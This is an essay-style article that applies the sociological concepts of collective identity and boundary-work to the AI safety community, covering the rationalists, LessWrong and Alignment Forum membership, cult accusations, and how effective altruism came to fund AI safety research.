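# Collective identity and boundary-work in the AI safety community

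## Collective identity, boundary-work and the AI safety community

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, campaigners and forum members who work on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence and recognise one another as doing so. Many worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the community grew out of two others, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA). The rationalists gathered around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began a long series of blog posts on human reasoning in 2006 and opened the forum LessWrong in 2009. EA is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Its first organisations were founded between 2007 and 2009, and it got its name in 2011.

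AI safety research began in the early 2000s at a small institute that Yudkowsky helped found, and many machine-learning researchers at companies and universities took it up from about 2016. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI systems. Their community formed around a workshop that began in 2014 and a conference that began in 2018. Some people belong to several of these groups.

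People in and around the AI safety community have argued for years over who belongs to it and what to call it. Sociologists have two concepts suited to analyzing such arguments: collective identity, from research on social movements, and boundary-work, from research on science. Scholars developed the first with lesbian feminists in mind and the second with Victorian physicists in mind. Applying these concepts to AI safety is therefore an interpretation, which the evidence in a given dispute may or may not support.

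### How identity became a question

For much of the 1970s, the leading American accounts of protest focused on resources. Scholars asked what money, organisation and allies a movement had, and why a rational person would join when she could benefit without taking part. Marxists had long explained protest by class interest. Neither explanation fitted the movements then growing in Western Europe and North America, which scholars came to call the "new social movements". Feminists, ecologists, peace campaigners and gay and lesbian activists did not share a class, and many of them wanted to change how people lived and saw themselves at least as much as the law. Whittier, in *Identity Politics, Consciousness Raising, and Visibility Politics*, describes this side of women's organising as aimed "less at policy and law than at culture and subjectivity".

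Her history of consciousness-raising illustrates what the older accounts left out. In 1968 Kathy Sarachild, of New York Radical Women, presented a workshop on the practice at a national conference. Within a couple of years small groups of women were meeting in nearly every part of the United States to compare their experiences of work, sex, medical treatment and childhood. They found that troubles each woman had put down to her own failings were common. The women had shared an interest before they met, but many of them now also had a grievance to organise around and a group in whose name to press it.

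The Italian sociologist Alberto Melucci generalized this kind of observation. His 1988 essay, as summarized in *Soc 924*, an annotated reading list for a University of Wisconsin sociology course, argues that scholars have to find out how people produce the unity that an observer sees. He thought writers on collective action had taken for granted that a movement is a single thing and that its being collective needs no explanation. In a 1995 essay, Melucci listed what people need to produce this unity: some shared understanding of their ends, their means and the field in which they act; active relationships with one another; and enough feeling invested in the whole to count themselves part of it. Members keep reworking all of this, so Melucci saw collective identity as a continuing process that includes quarrels over who "we" are. AI safety people's failure to agree on a name for themselves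 is therefore poor evidence that they are not a group.

In *Collective Identity in Social Movement Communities* (1992), Verta Taylor and Nancy Whittier studied lesbian feminism in the United States from the early 1970s onwards. They divided its members' sense of "we" into boundaries, consciousness and negotiation, which made collective identity something a fieldworker could observe and record.

Boundaries distinguish members from everyone else. Ghaziani (2011), in *Post-Gay Collective Identity Construction*, retells the case and lists the institutions the women built for themselves: health centres, rape crisis centres, bookshops, record companies, newspapers, and poetry and writing clubs. The women also drew a moral contrast, prizing cooperation, pacifism, an ethic of care and knowledge gained from experience as female, and condemning hierarchy, competition, violence and abstraction as male.

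Consciousness is the members' account of what they have in common and what opposes them, which they pass on in speeches, writings and films. Negotiation is their daily use of dress, manner and speech to reject the wider society's description of them. Whittier later renamed this component the politicisation of everyday life. Her examples, from women's movements generally, include women who stopped removing body hair, entered trades that few women entered, or tried to raise children free of sexism. These women were acting on a collective identity even outside protests.

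People can sincerely use the same name for their group and still disagree about who belongs to it. Early second-wave feminists spoke of a sisterhood of all women, but Whittier writes that in practice they had white, middle-class women in mind. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists, published a statement that treated race and sex as inseparable. Many Black and multiracial feminists thought that someone with no commitment to anti-racism was not fully a feminist.

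The most convenient definition of collective identity comes from a 2001 review article by Francesca Polletta and James Jasper, which Ghaziani quotes. They define it as a person's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a broader community, category, practice or institution. The connection can be to people one has never met, because the shared status can be imagined as well as experienced. It also does not require membership. Someone who reads LessWrong every day and agrees with most of it, but refuses to be called a rationalist, has a cognitive connection to the rationalists and possibly no emotional one.

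Polletta and Jasper added that outsiders may be the first to construct an identity, as with "Hispanics" in the United States, and may go on enforcing it. The identity still depends on some acceptance by the people it names, but they did not say how much is enough. The *Soc 924* list includes two studies of how people respond to what others say about them. In 2002, Rachel Einwohner found that opponents' claims about animal rights activists affected how the activists saw themselves. In a 1987 study of 168 homeless people, David Snow and Leon Anderson heard some of them distance themselves in conversation from an identity that others would have given them. Organisations do something similar in press statements. A disavowal is a public statement by a person or organisation that they do not belong to a group with which others associate them. It may be true, or it may be a way of managing a connection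 that does exist.

They also warned in their review that scholars had used collective identity to explain so much (why movements arise, who joins them, which tactics they choose and what they achieve) that the concept risked explaining nothing. A researcher can easily reason in a circle by seeing people act together, inferring that they share an identity, and then using that identity to explain why they act together. To avoid this, researchers need evidence of identity (names, rituals, friendships, what people call themselves) that is separate from the conduct that identity is supposed to explain.

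### Boundary-work among scientists

Philosophers long tried to define what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the possibility that evidence could refute a theory, and the sociologist Robert Merton pointed to the norms that scientists share. By the early 1980s some scholars had given up the search. Thomas Gieryn, an American sociologist, noticed that people settle the question all the time in practice. For example, administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, therefore studied how scientists draw the line in public and what they gain by it. He defined boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science (to its practitioners, methods, knowledge, values or organisation)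 to mark other activities as outside it.

His main case is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few posts and little money. The clergy stood in his way because they had a say over what schools and universities taught and claimed authority over natural events. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871, clergymen credited the public prayers said for him. Tyndall encouraged a test that would compare one hospital's death rates before and after the nation prayed for its patients. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious row.

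Engineers and mechanics posed a different obstacle. Many Britons believed that practical men had built the steam engine and the telegraph without any help from science. If so, there was little case for spending public money on research. Tyndall faced this problem himself while advising the Board of Trade on lighthouse lighting from 1866. The officials sided with the engineers, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

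Tyndall described science as useful, empirical, sceptical of authority and free of emotion when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical when he contrasted it with mechanics. He told an audience in Glasgow in 1876 that brewers had learned the conditions of success from long experience but had never learned the reasons, so they could not explain why their beer went sour. In his account, the investigator wants knowledge and the mechanic wants to make money. He had relied heavily on the usefulness of science in arguing against the clergy, but he now treated usefulness as slightly vulgar, and asked what practical value Homer's *Iliad* had.

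Gieryn attributes the switch to the different obstacles Tyndall faced. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists would recover their investments in research through profits, so the case for government grants had to rest on something other than profit. Yet Gieryn declines to call Tyndall a hypocrite, because science really is both empirical and theoretical, and both useful and pure. These tensions give scientists several defensible descriptions to choose from, and their interests guide the choice. A boundary-work reading therefore does not require the speaker to be insincere.

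In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists and anatomists both claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, each the seat of a faculty such as benevolence or combativeness, and that an expert could judge the size of each organ from the bumps on the skull. George Combe, their most vocal Scottish advocate, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists of the city's medical school and their allies tried to discredit him. They argued that phrenologists let religious and political ambitions spoil their judgement, proposed theories too vague to test, and appealed to the public instead of to experts. Combe answered each charge. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments on the cerebellum, which Combe believed to be larger in men, and found the opposite, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative"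 science, not an exact one. He told audiences in 1818 to observe nature for themselves, and he compared himself to Galileo.

The anatomists won their dispute with the phrenologists. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Combe remained excluded, but physiological psychologists adopted parts of the work of Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology. A group can evidently exclude a rival and still keep some of what his school taught.

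Gieryn explains how the anatomists won the authority to reject phrenology. They may have been right to reject it, but his explanation would hold whichever side had the better science. Hamilton's experiments still pose a problem for his account, because they look like ordinary tests of a claim. To distinguish exclusion from quality control, we would need to know whether the anatomists held their own theories to the same standard, and Gieryn says little about that.

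His remaining case concerns scientists who already had public money and wanted to keep control of how they used it. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was profiting from open American research. That August the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a meeting of optical engineers in San Diego. In September a National Academy of Sciences panel drawn from science, industry and government published a report on secrecy that separated basic university research from its technological uses. The panel found that Soviet gains came from legal equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, and only in very small part from scientific communication, so it concluded that the government should leave university research unrestricted. It also reminded legislators that America's technological lead depends on basic science, and noted that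 federal funding of universities had levelled off about fifteen years earlier.

Both claims can be true, since basic knowledge may eventually lead to hardware. Gieryn is interested in how the panel distinguished sharply between basic and applied science when it wanted freedom from control, but let the distinction blur when it wanted money. The panel had no guarantee of success, and Gieryn notes that by February 1983 the administration had begun reviewing how to control the publication of sensitive papers.

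In his conclusion, Gieryn names three aims for which members of a profession are likely to draw such lines. When they seek to expand into ground that another profession claims, they heighten the contrast with their rivals, as Tyndall did. When they seek to monopolise authority and resources, they turn rivals within the field into outsiders with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur", as happened to Combe. When they seek to protect their autonomy, they blame outsiders for the consequences of their work, roughly as the academy's panel did with the exporters and the spies. Gieryn thought the same style was common among physicians and artists, and that it would also serve to separate disciplines and schools of thought within science, a range that easily includes a dispute over what counts as AI safety research.

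### Expulsion and likeness

Gieryn studied scientists addressing the public and politicians, while Taylor and Whittier studied lesbian feminists who built their "we" largely among themselves. Joshua Gamson's 1997 article on exclusion in gay and lesbian movements brought the outside audience into the study of identity. He compared two membership disputes, one between the International Lesbian and Gay Association and the North American Man/Boy Love Association, and one over transsexual women at the Michigan Womyn's Music Festival. Gamson wrote, in a phrase Ghaziani quotes, that a movement's "us" hardens "also against *thems inside*", meaning subgroups fighting for recognition as legitimate members.

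Gamson also argued that movements often expel members to show people who will never join what sort of movement they are. The international association had gained consultative status at the United Nations, and American politicians attacked that status by citing its links with the Man/Boy Love Association. The international association expelled the group in 1994. Many members had their own objections to the group and would have had them without outside pressure, but the attacks meant that keeping the group now put the association's UN status at risk.

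Expelling an embarrassing member is closer to the protection of autonomy than to monopolisation, although in both cases insiders turn other insiders into outsiders. Edinburgh's anatomists wanted sole possession of an authority that Combe also claimed, whereas an organisation that expels an embarrassing member seldom wants anything he has. It wants outsiders to stop attributing his conduct to it.

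Activists watched by outsiders can also stress how much they resemble everyone else. Ghaziani studied a lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender student organisation at an American college, using its archives and interviews with its members. He places the students in a "post-gay" era, which he dates from 1998 and in which gay people increasingly join the mainstream while differences among them multiply. Earlier activists had built their identity on "us versus them", but in his account later ones worked with "us *and* them", muting the distinction and building bridges to the straight majority. One student organisation cannot establish how common this is, but it is enough to challenge the assumption that a group needs an opponent to define its identity. The case also fits earlier work by the sociologist Mary Bernstein, who found that lesbian and gay activists celebrated or suppressed their differences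 depending on the political setting.

A collective identity based on likeness to the mainstream also excludes people. Ghaziani points out that post-gay identity suits people whose lives already follow conventional norms of gender and monogamy, and does little for anyone else. A movement whose members present themselves as ordinary has a reason to be embarrassed by people who are not. In AI safety, a researcher who describes the work as normal engineering and a campaigner who describes it as a fight for survival may both be building a collective identity, the first by stressing likeness to outsiders and the second by stressing difference, and each may find the other inconvenient.

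### Five questions for each dispute

The theories differ most over what people gain by drawing a boundary. For Taylor and Whittier, they gain solidarity, because members know who their allies are and are readier to act together. For Gieryn, scientists gain professional authority, which they can use to secure grants, jobs and the attention of government. Both theories are relevant to the AI safety community, whose members publish papers and compete for funding, but also sign open letters, donate money and, in many cases, socialize with people who share the cause.

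The theories also lead one to expect different things. If a line serves solidarity, members should keep it up when no outsider is looking, in their friendships and their slang, and giving it up should hurt. If it serves authority, the wording should change with the audience, and private ties may cross the line freely. A single statement can fit either account. Someone who dropped the name "effective altruist" after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, may have lost faith in the movement or may have wanted to protect a career in policy, and the announcement would read much the same. Evidence from outside the statement has to decide, and five questions help to collect it:

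1. Who draws the line? It may be a member, a company's spokesperson, a journalist or a government official. If outsiders draw it, one also has to ask how far the people inside accept it.
2. What contrast do they draw? The thing to record is which traits they give to their own side and which to the other, and whether the traits change when the rival does.
3. Before which audience do they draw it? A forum post for fellow members and testimony to legislators are different acts even where the words agree.
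4. What is at stake? Possible answers include solidarity among members, funding, jobs, influence over policy, freedom from regulation and escape from blame.
5. Do ties of people, money and co-authorship match the line? Career histories, grant records and the author lists of papers are evidence here, and the people who drew the line did not write them for the occasion.

Ties between researchers, such as co-authorship, are the hardest evidence to obtain and the easiest to misread. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, so researchers would choose similar co-authors even without any boundary-work. Division of labour produces the same pattern. Cardiologists seldom publish with dermatologists because they specialise in different things, not because the two groups are competing for authority. Anyone who interprets the quarrel between AI safety and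 AI ethics as boundary-work must first consider that the two sides may simply study different problems with different methods.

Several findings would suggest a division of labour rather than boundary-work. People on each side might describe the other's work as worth doing and send it students and funders. They might explain the difference in the same way to every audience, whereas Tyndall changed his account depending on the rival he was discussing. They might apply their standard to their own allies and accept the losses. The separation might also have existed before either side had anything to gain from it. Any one of these findings would weaken the boundary-work interpretation, and all of them together would leave little support for it.

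Close ties between a person and a group they disavow also need careful interpretation. People do leave movements, and their list of co-authors can take years to change. A disavowal may therefore be sincere even when the person's employer, funder and co-authors all belong to the group, though it is natural to suspect that it is for show.

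## The rationalists: a shared identity among people wary of group identity

Yudkowsky published his early essays almost daily on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He wrote about common errors of judgement, probability, quantum physics and how to change one's mind. The essays, which readers came to call the Sequences, run to several thousand pages. Each essay builds on earlier ones, so newcomers who wanted to follow the discussion had to go back and read those. On LessWrong, readers could write their own posts and vote on other people's. Members later reread the essays in order, with a discussion thread for each.

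Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that he finished in 2015 and that still brings people to the forum. Some readers began to meet, and some moved in together. In the Asterisk article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan, a member of the community, names Benton House as the first rationalist group house. Lightcone Infrastructure now runs both LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley. Yudkowsky's readers did most of this community-building themselves, and Brennan writes that he has kept his distance from it throughout.

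Figures on how rationalists take part come from a survey that a volunteer, writing as Screwtape, runs most winters. He published the 2024 results in March 2025. He hoped to analyse the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) by late January, but in June 2026 LessWrong's *Surveys* page still listed nothing newer than the 2024 results. Only 279 people answered the 2024 survey, half as many as the year before and under a tenth of the 3,083 who answered in 2016. They chose to respond to a notice on the forum, so they are probably more involved than the average reader. 27% said they had written a post that earned a front-page tag, but Screwtape refused to believe that the share was that high among users in general.

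### Boundaries, consciousness and negotiation

Taylor and Whittier's three components fit this material fairly well, though the reading has no published study behind it.

Like the lesbian feminists, rationalists have built their own institutions: the forum, podcasts, workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, and a winter ceremony called the Secular Solstice. They also have a private vocabulary. To "update" is to change one's mind on evidence, and a "mind-killing" subject, such as politics, is one on which people stop reasoning and defend their side. Anyone can learn these words, but using them easily shows that a person has done the reading. Rationalists draw a moral contrast between people who follow the evidence and people who argue for a side.

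Most respondents, though, take part in the community mainly by reading. Most (65%) had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and only 16% went regularly. About 22% had attended a Solstice and 7% a full workshop, whereas 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. Closer ties were less common, although 13% had found a job or an employee through the community and 9% had had a relationship with someone they met there.

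Taylor and Whittier use "consciousness" to mean a group's shared account of what opposes it. For rationalists, that opponent is unusual because it is the faults of human brains, including their own. Women in consciousness-raising groups traced their troubles to society, whereas rationalists start from errors that psychologists find in nearly everybody and try to correct them through personal training. This gives rationalists plenty to do together without any particular people to oppose.

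Negotiation, the use of everyday conduct to reject the wider society's expectations, is easy to find among rationalists. They put numbers on their beliefs and offer bets in ordinary conversation. Some declare "Crocker's rules", inviting blunt criticism and promising not to take offence, though critics say that people who invoke the rules mostly want to be rude themselves. A fifth of the survey's respondents preferred polyamorous relationships. Some of them would live this way even if they had never heard of LessWrong, so these habits are evidence of a shared culture only when members connect them with being rationalists.

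### Taught to distrust groups, then told to act as one

In December 2007, before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky's *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* discussed a story in *The Register* by the journalist Cade Metz, which alleged that Wikipedia's leading administrators were banning critics and suspected spies. Yudkowsky warned readers against blaming the ideal of an encyclopedia or the character of people who would write one. He argued that people ordinarily favour their own group, so any group with a cause will drift towards cultishness unless its members keep working against it. The summary in the later discussion thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, adds that founding a group on rationality gives it no protection. Later that month, Yudkowsky made fun of the kind of member who reads that cults deprive people of sleep, notices that his own group does not, and stops worrying.

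LessWrong readers took a related lesson from *Keep Your Identity Small*, an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2009). Graham asked why any mention of religion on a forum starts a fight when a mention of the programming language Javascript does not. His answer was that people feel they need some expertise to comment on Javascript but only strong beliefs to comment on religion, and that they treat those beliefs as part of who they are. He concluded that if nobody can think clearly about what has become part of their identity, the best plan is to "let as few things into your identity as possible". One LessWrong member recommended the essay in *Suggestion: Read Paul Graham*. Another, commenting on *Keep Your Identity Fluid*, described the advice as a program he had installed in his head to watch for emotional attachments to groups.

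A month after Graham's essay, Yudkowsky complained about the results of this sort of training. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* he compared the annual appeal at his childhood synagogue, where members called out their pledges from their seats, with an online appeal he had once run for a non-profit, whose audience was largely atheists, programmers and science-fiction fans. People who decided not to give told the whole mailing list why, while donors and supporters wrote to him privately. Anyone following the list would have thought that hardly anybody was giving. Yudkowsky blamed a culture in which people voice disagreement eagerly and find agreement embarrassing, and he thought it no more rational than the opposite habit. He wanted people who agreed to say so publicly.

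These essays do not contradict one another, because a person can announce a donation without letting loyalty decide what she believes about the charity. In practice, though, readers on guard against cults have learned to be suspicious of a room full of people calling out their agreement, and they have no rule for telling whether that agreement comes from loyalty. Attachment to a group is also a common explanation of why a rational person joins a movement, and it is the one rationalists had learned to mistrust.

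Members prefer to call themselves "aspiring rationalists", which helps them reconcile a shared identity with their wariness of group identity. "Rationalist" alone can sound like a boast. Adding "aspiring" makes it a goal, so members who discover that they have reasoned badly can still use the name. Graham made a similar allowance when he suggested that "scientist" might be a safe identity because it does not commit anyone to a particular belief. Screwtape similarly writes that he came for the art of rationality and does not claim to have it. But the modest name still defines a group, and it draws a boundary between members and people who think they are already rational.

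In the survey's questions about skills, 36% of respondents said they were very comfortable speaking the truth against social pressure, while 21% said the same about calibration, the skill of being right 80% of the time when one is 80% sure. Screwtape did not believe the 36% figure. Independence is part of how rationalists see themselves, so they may well overrate their own.

### A member's theory of the tribe

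Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, has written the most widely read rationalist blog, first as *Slate Star Codex* and then as *Astral Codex Ten*. His essay *The Ideology Is Not The Movement* (2016) begins with the split between Sunni and Shia Muslims. Alexander concludes that the dispute usually cited to explain the split, over who should succeed as caliph, cannot be what holds each side together or keeps the two apart. Both candidates died some fourteen centuries ago, and the caliphate no longer exists.

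He describes tribes as forming in stages. Some people already resemble one another in temperament and interests. A rallying flag then brings them together. They develop jargon, heroes, jokes, manners and enemies, which come to matter more than the flag. Eventually the tribe may dissolve back into its surroundings. For the rationalists, he says, the flag was the Sequences, which gathered a certain kind of mathematical, computer-minded person. The 2024 survey fits this description. About 58% of respondents worked or studied in computing, and 92% were male at birth, a trait they had before they joined.

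Alexander's essay was partly a reply to people who kept asking what rationalists believe. He thought it was a mistake to look for a defining belief, since many people who care about reasoning well have nothing to do with the community, and many members reject one or another of its typical opinions. In *What the Haters Hate* (2018), the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich extended the argument to people who detest a tribe. They need not oppose its stated goals, because the tribe and its goals may have little to do with each other. By the same reasoning, a critic who cannot stand rationalists may still be worried about AI.

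Melucci would have agreed that shared beliefs do not explain why a group holds together. He would have been less willing to treat the group's purpose as a rallying flag, because he thought that working out a purpose together is much of what makes people a "we". In Alexander's account, the members' similarity comes first and the purpose becomes less important over time. Alexander also describes groups as developing in stages, which Melucci did not.

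Alexander relies on the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, which somewhat weakens his argument. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups, which soon developed their own customs and came to hate each other. Sherif had picked the boys to be as alike as possible, so a tribe can evidently form with almost no difference between its members and everyone else. The likeness among rationalists may therefore explain who joined but not why they stayed. Coelho (2026), in *Cultures, communities, and atomization*, discussed the concept of a tribe from Alexander's essay ten years after it appeared.

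### Who may post

People can become rationalists in Alexander's sense without anyone's permission. Posting where alignment researchers will read is harder. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.)

Anyone can read LessWrong and open an account, but moderators review what new users submit. Readers' votes then give each post and author a score, called karma, and the votes of high-scoring members count for more. In *Raemon's Shortform*, the moderator Raemon wrote that there were about thirty new users to process on a typical morning. He thought the team rejected more than half, and probably more than three quarters, because a language model had written their text, though a colleague's table suggested a lower count. The site lists rejected posts publicly, so anyone can check the decisions. This screening looks much more like quality control than like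 Gieryn's monopolisation. Karma is a subtler form of control, because established members decide what gets noticed.

The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, it opened in October 2018 to replace the smaller Agent Foundations Forum, and its founders wanted a place where leading researchers could exchange ideas and newcomers could enter the field. The Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* states that moderators vet both members and submissions heavily, and advises beginners to read four introductory series and then try out their own ideas on LessWrong. Members can post and comment without approval, and their votes carry Alignment Forum karma. A non-member's submission appears on LessWrong at once and goes into a queue, and the *AF Non Member Submission Success* notice says a decision will come within three days.

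The criteria for membership are vague. A moderator explained in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* that he would read a person's comments and ask himself, "would I reliably promote content like this?" He found it hard to say what sort of comment he meant. He had also approved people whose alignment work he knew and thought was good. Many editors choose contributors this way, but it favours people the editors already know.

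In 2021, the moderators of the Alignment Forum refused membership to Peter Hase, a machine-learning researcher, even though the forum had published a post under his name. He and Owen Shen had spent months on the post, which summarised 70 papers about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Hase protested in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that the process had been long and opaque, and that such treatment was a bad sign for the community. He had evidently met the forum's standard for a post, but he lacked the trust that lets a member publish without review.

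A participant in the discussion that followed raised a different problem, predicting that other researchers would be put off on hearing that the way into a forum about AI safety was through a forum about rationality, which belonged to "this other community". Defenders replied that the rules were in a FAQ at the top of the front page. This answered the charge of secrecy, but not the complaint about having to go through the rationality forum. By its third birthday the AI safety forum had several hundred contributors and about two thousand posts. Researchers it turned away could still publish at conferences, but they missed the attention of a fairly small group of colleagues. To get that attention, even people with no interest in rationalism had to go through a rationalist forum.

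### Members, sort of

Screwtape's survey asked people which communities they belonged to and let them answer "sorta." For LessWrong, 45% said yes, 42% sorta and 12% no. Readers of Alexander's blog are more detached. In *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), which covers nearly 6,000 people, only 13% said they identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, while 44% chose sorta and another 44% said no.

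The larger sample is no more random than the smaller one, but it probably represents casual readers better, since every subscriber gets an email about the survey. In both surveys, many people accept the connection but hesitate over the name. A simpler explanation than Graham's advice is that "sorta" appeals to people who read a website but seldom meet its other readers. Screwtape's invitation to the 2025 survey teased people who call themselves "rationalist adjacent" and asked them to take it anyway. In his *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), he wanted to reach the whole "rationalist diaspora", including people who no longer use the site.

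### The cult charge

In February 2021 the *New York Times* published an article by Cade Metz on Alexander and the rationalists. Metz's story about Wikipedia had prompted Yudkowsky's essay on cults thirteen years earlier. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021) read the new article as arguing that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He accepted this in a way, arguing that some people who are taught to think for themselves will think bad things, but that the benefit is worth the risk. He assumes that rationalists think for themselves, which people who call the group a cult deny.

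Other critics dispute the community's claim to reason. The writer Elizabeth Sandifer, whom the blog post *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024) quotes with approval, says that the LessWrong community "consists almost entirely of hobbyists" engaged in reinvention. Calling them hobbyists discredits them in the same way that, in Gieryn's account, professionals shut out rivals by calling them amateurs. Sandifer's description may still be accurate, since most respondents to the survey are amateurs in philosophy and psychology, subjects that the Sequences cover at length.

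Screwtape has partly tested whether this reading improves judgement. He scored 80 people on probability questions from the 2023 survey using the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything gives a score of 0.25. The group averaged 0.213, and those who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212. There were too few people and questions to show that the essays are useless, and he had no outsiders for comparison, but the result doesn't support the claim that reading them makes people better forecasters.

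Members have responded in several ways to being called a cult. Alexander thought that people who used the term had lost the words for anything between a cult and a crowd of isolated individuals. One member checked the community against six warning signs from the sociologist Eileen Barker and found that between two and four applied. A visitor to Yudkowsky's institute admitted that its staff expected everyone to have read most of the Sequences, but pointed out that these included the essays on cults. LessWrong's index of posts about cults runs from 2007 to 2023 and includes one by Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, on how rationalists and effective altruists "sometimes turn crazy".

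A willingness to discuss the danger proves little, as Yudkowsky himself warned. Disagreement with the founder is better evidence, and the 2024 survey clearly shows that readers at large do not simply follow him. Yudkowsky argued at length in the Sequences for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but the median respondent gave it a probability of 50%, and a quarter gave it 20% or less. He has also long urged people to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, but only 5% had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, and 30% did not want to.

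However, a survey of readers could easily miss a small group living in one house, and the Asterisk article is about such groups. They include the Zizians, a splinter group that police have linked to several killings. Several of the people Brennan interviewed said that the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running one, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation. The trouble comes from some of the people the essays attract, who want an authority they can trust and may find a worse one than Yudkowsky. The cult charge is therefore much stronger against certain small groups than against the thousands of people who read a forum.

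### Whether a rationalist has to worry about AI

Yudkowsky worried about AI before he wrote the Sequences, and he has said that he turned to rationality partly because people could not follow his arguments about AI. Not all of his readers took up the cause. In a 2024 survey, they were asked whether they belonged to the AI alignment community, and 24% said yes, 29% said "sorta" and 47% (123 people) said no. At least 76 of those 123, over a quarter of all respondents, said they belonged at least loosely to LessWrong, since only 32 respondents said they did not and 15 skipped that question.

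People can fear AI without joining any group. The survey's questions on risk are of limited help because the published results include no separate probability for an AI catastrophe. The median respondent put the chance of a global catastrophe of any kind, including pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, at 30%, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 65%. The median guess for the singularity, the point at which technological change accelerates beyond human control, was 2040. Respondents generally take the subject seriously, but a definition of the community that required agreement about the danger would exclude many of them.

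The forum's description of itself does not require it either. LessWrong's About page calls the site "dedicated to improving human reasoning and decision-making". Screwtape, who runs its survey and helps organise meetups around the world, says he skips most of its posts about AI.

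## How AI safety became part of effective altruism

Effective altruists first became known for comparing charities. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge-fund managers, created GiveWell to find the charities that did the most good per dollar. Giving What We Can, founded by philosophers, asked people in rich countries to pledge a tenth of their income. Both organisations favoured cheap, familiar treatments for diseases of poverty, such as bed nets against malaria and pills against parasitic worms. Estimates could change even for these treatments, and in 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming after reviewers found significant errors in the figures behind it.

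Effective altruists compare problems as well as charities, using three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra money or work would help) and neglectedness (how little other people are doing). These criteria apply to problems other than poverty. Human extinction scores very high on importance, especially for anyone who counts the people who would otherwise have lived, and in the early 2010s few people worked on the risk from AI. But the cause lacked the kind of evidence that had made bed nets attractive, because researchers cannot study human extinction with randomised trials.

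*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) examines how the movement's funders dealt with this difficulty. It combines three studies, on tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells and AI safety. For the AI safety study, Taillandier drew on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism (the project of remaking the human condition through technology), and then added 15 more. These interviews show how people justify their choices, but not how common each justification is.

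### A field without experts

In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He agreed with many of its most controversial views, including the view that an unfriendly AI could be an existential risk. But he admitted that he knew very little about AI, so he looked to people who ought to know more, and few of them endorsed MIRI.

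By 2015 Karnofsky had changed his mind. He was then running Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its investigators had talked informally to researchers and investors who had publicly warned of catastrophic risks, a selection likely to leave out skeptics. Karnofsky also credited an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the dangers than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. Between 2016 and 2023, Open Philanthropy granted more than $270 million for AI safety research, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $14 million to MIRI, which Karnofsky had once turned down.

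Taillandier and colleagues argue that effective altruists claim technical expertise of their own and use it to redraw the boundaries of expert communities. For example, health campaigners had labelled certain tropical diseases "neglected" to distinguish them from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, which attracted more money. A researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism counted all of these diseases as neglected, because even malaria was underfunded compared with other diseases. Effective altruists did not want to do the medical research themselves, but in AI safety they also set out to produce the experts.

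Part of this fits what Gieryn calls expansion, in which members of one profession claim authority that another holds. By saying that nobody had the relevant expertise, Karnofsky denied AI researchers an authority over AI risk that most people would have assumed they had. He also changed his standard. In 2011 he counted the silence of established people against MIRI, but a few years later he gave established people no special standing on the question. Tyndall changed his account of science in much the same way, depending on whether he was contrasting scientists with the clergy or with engineers.

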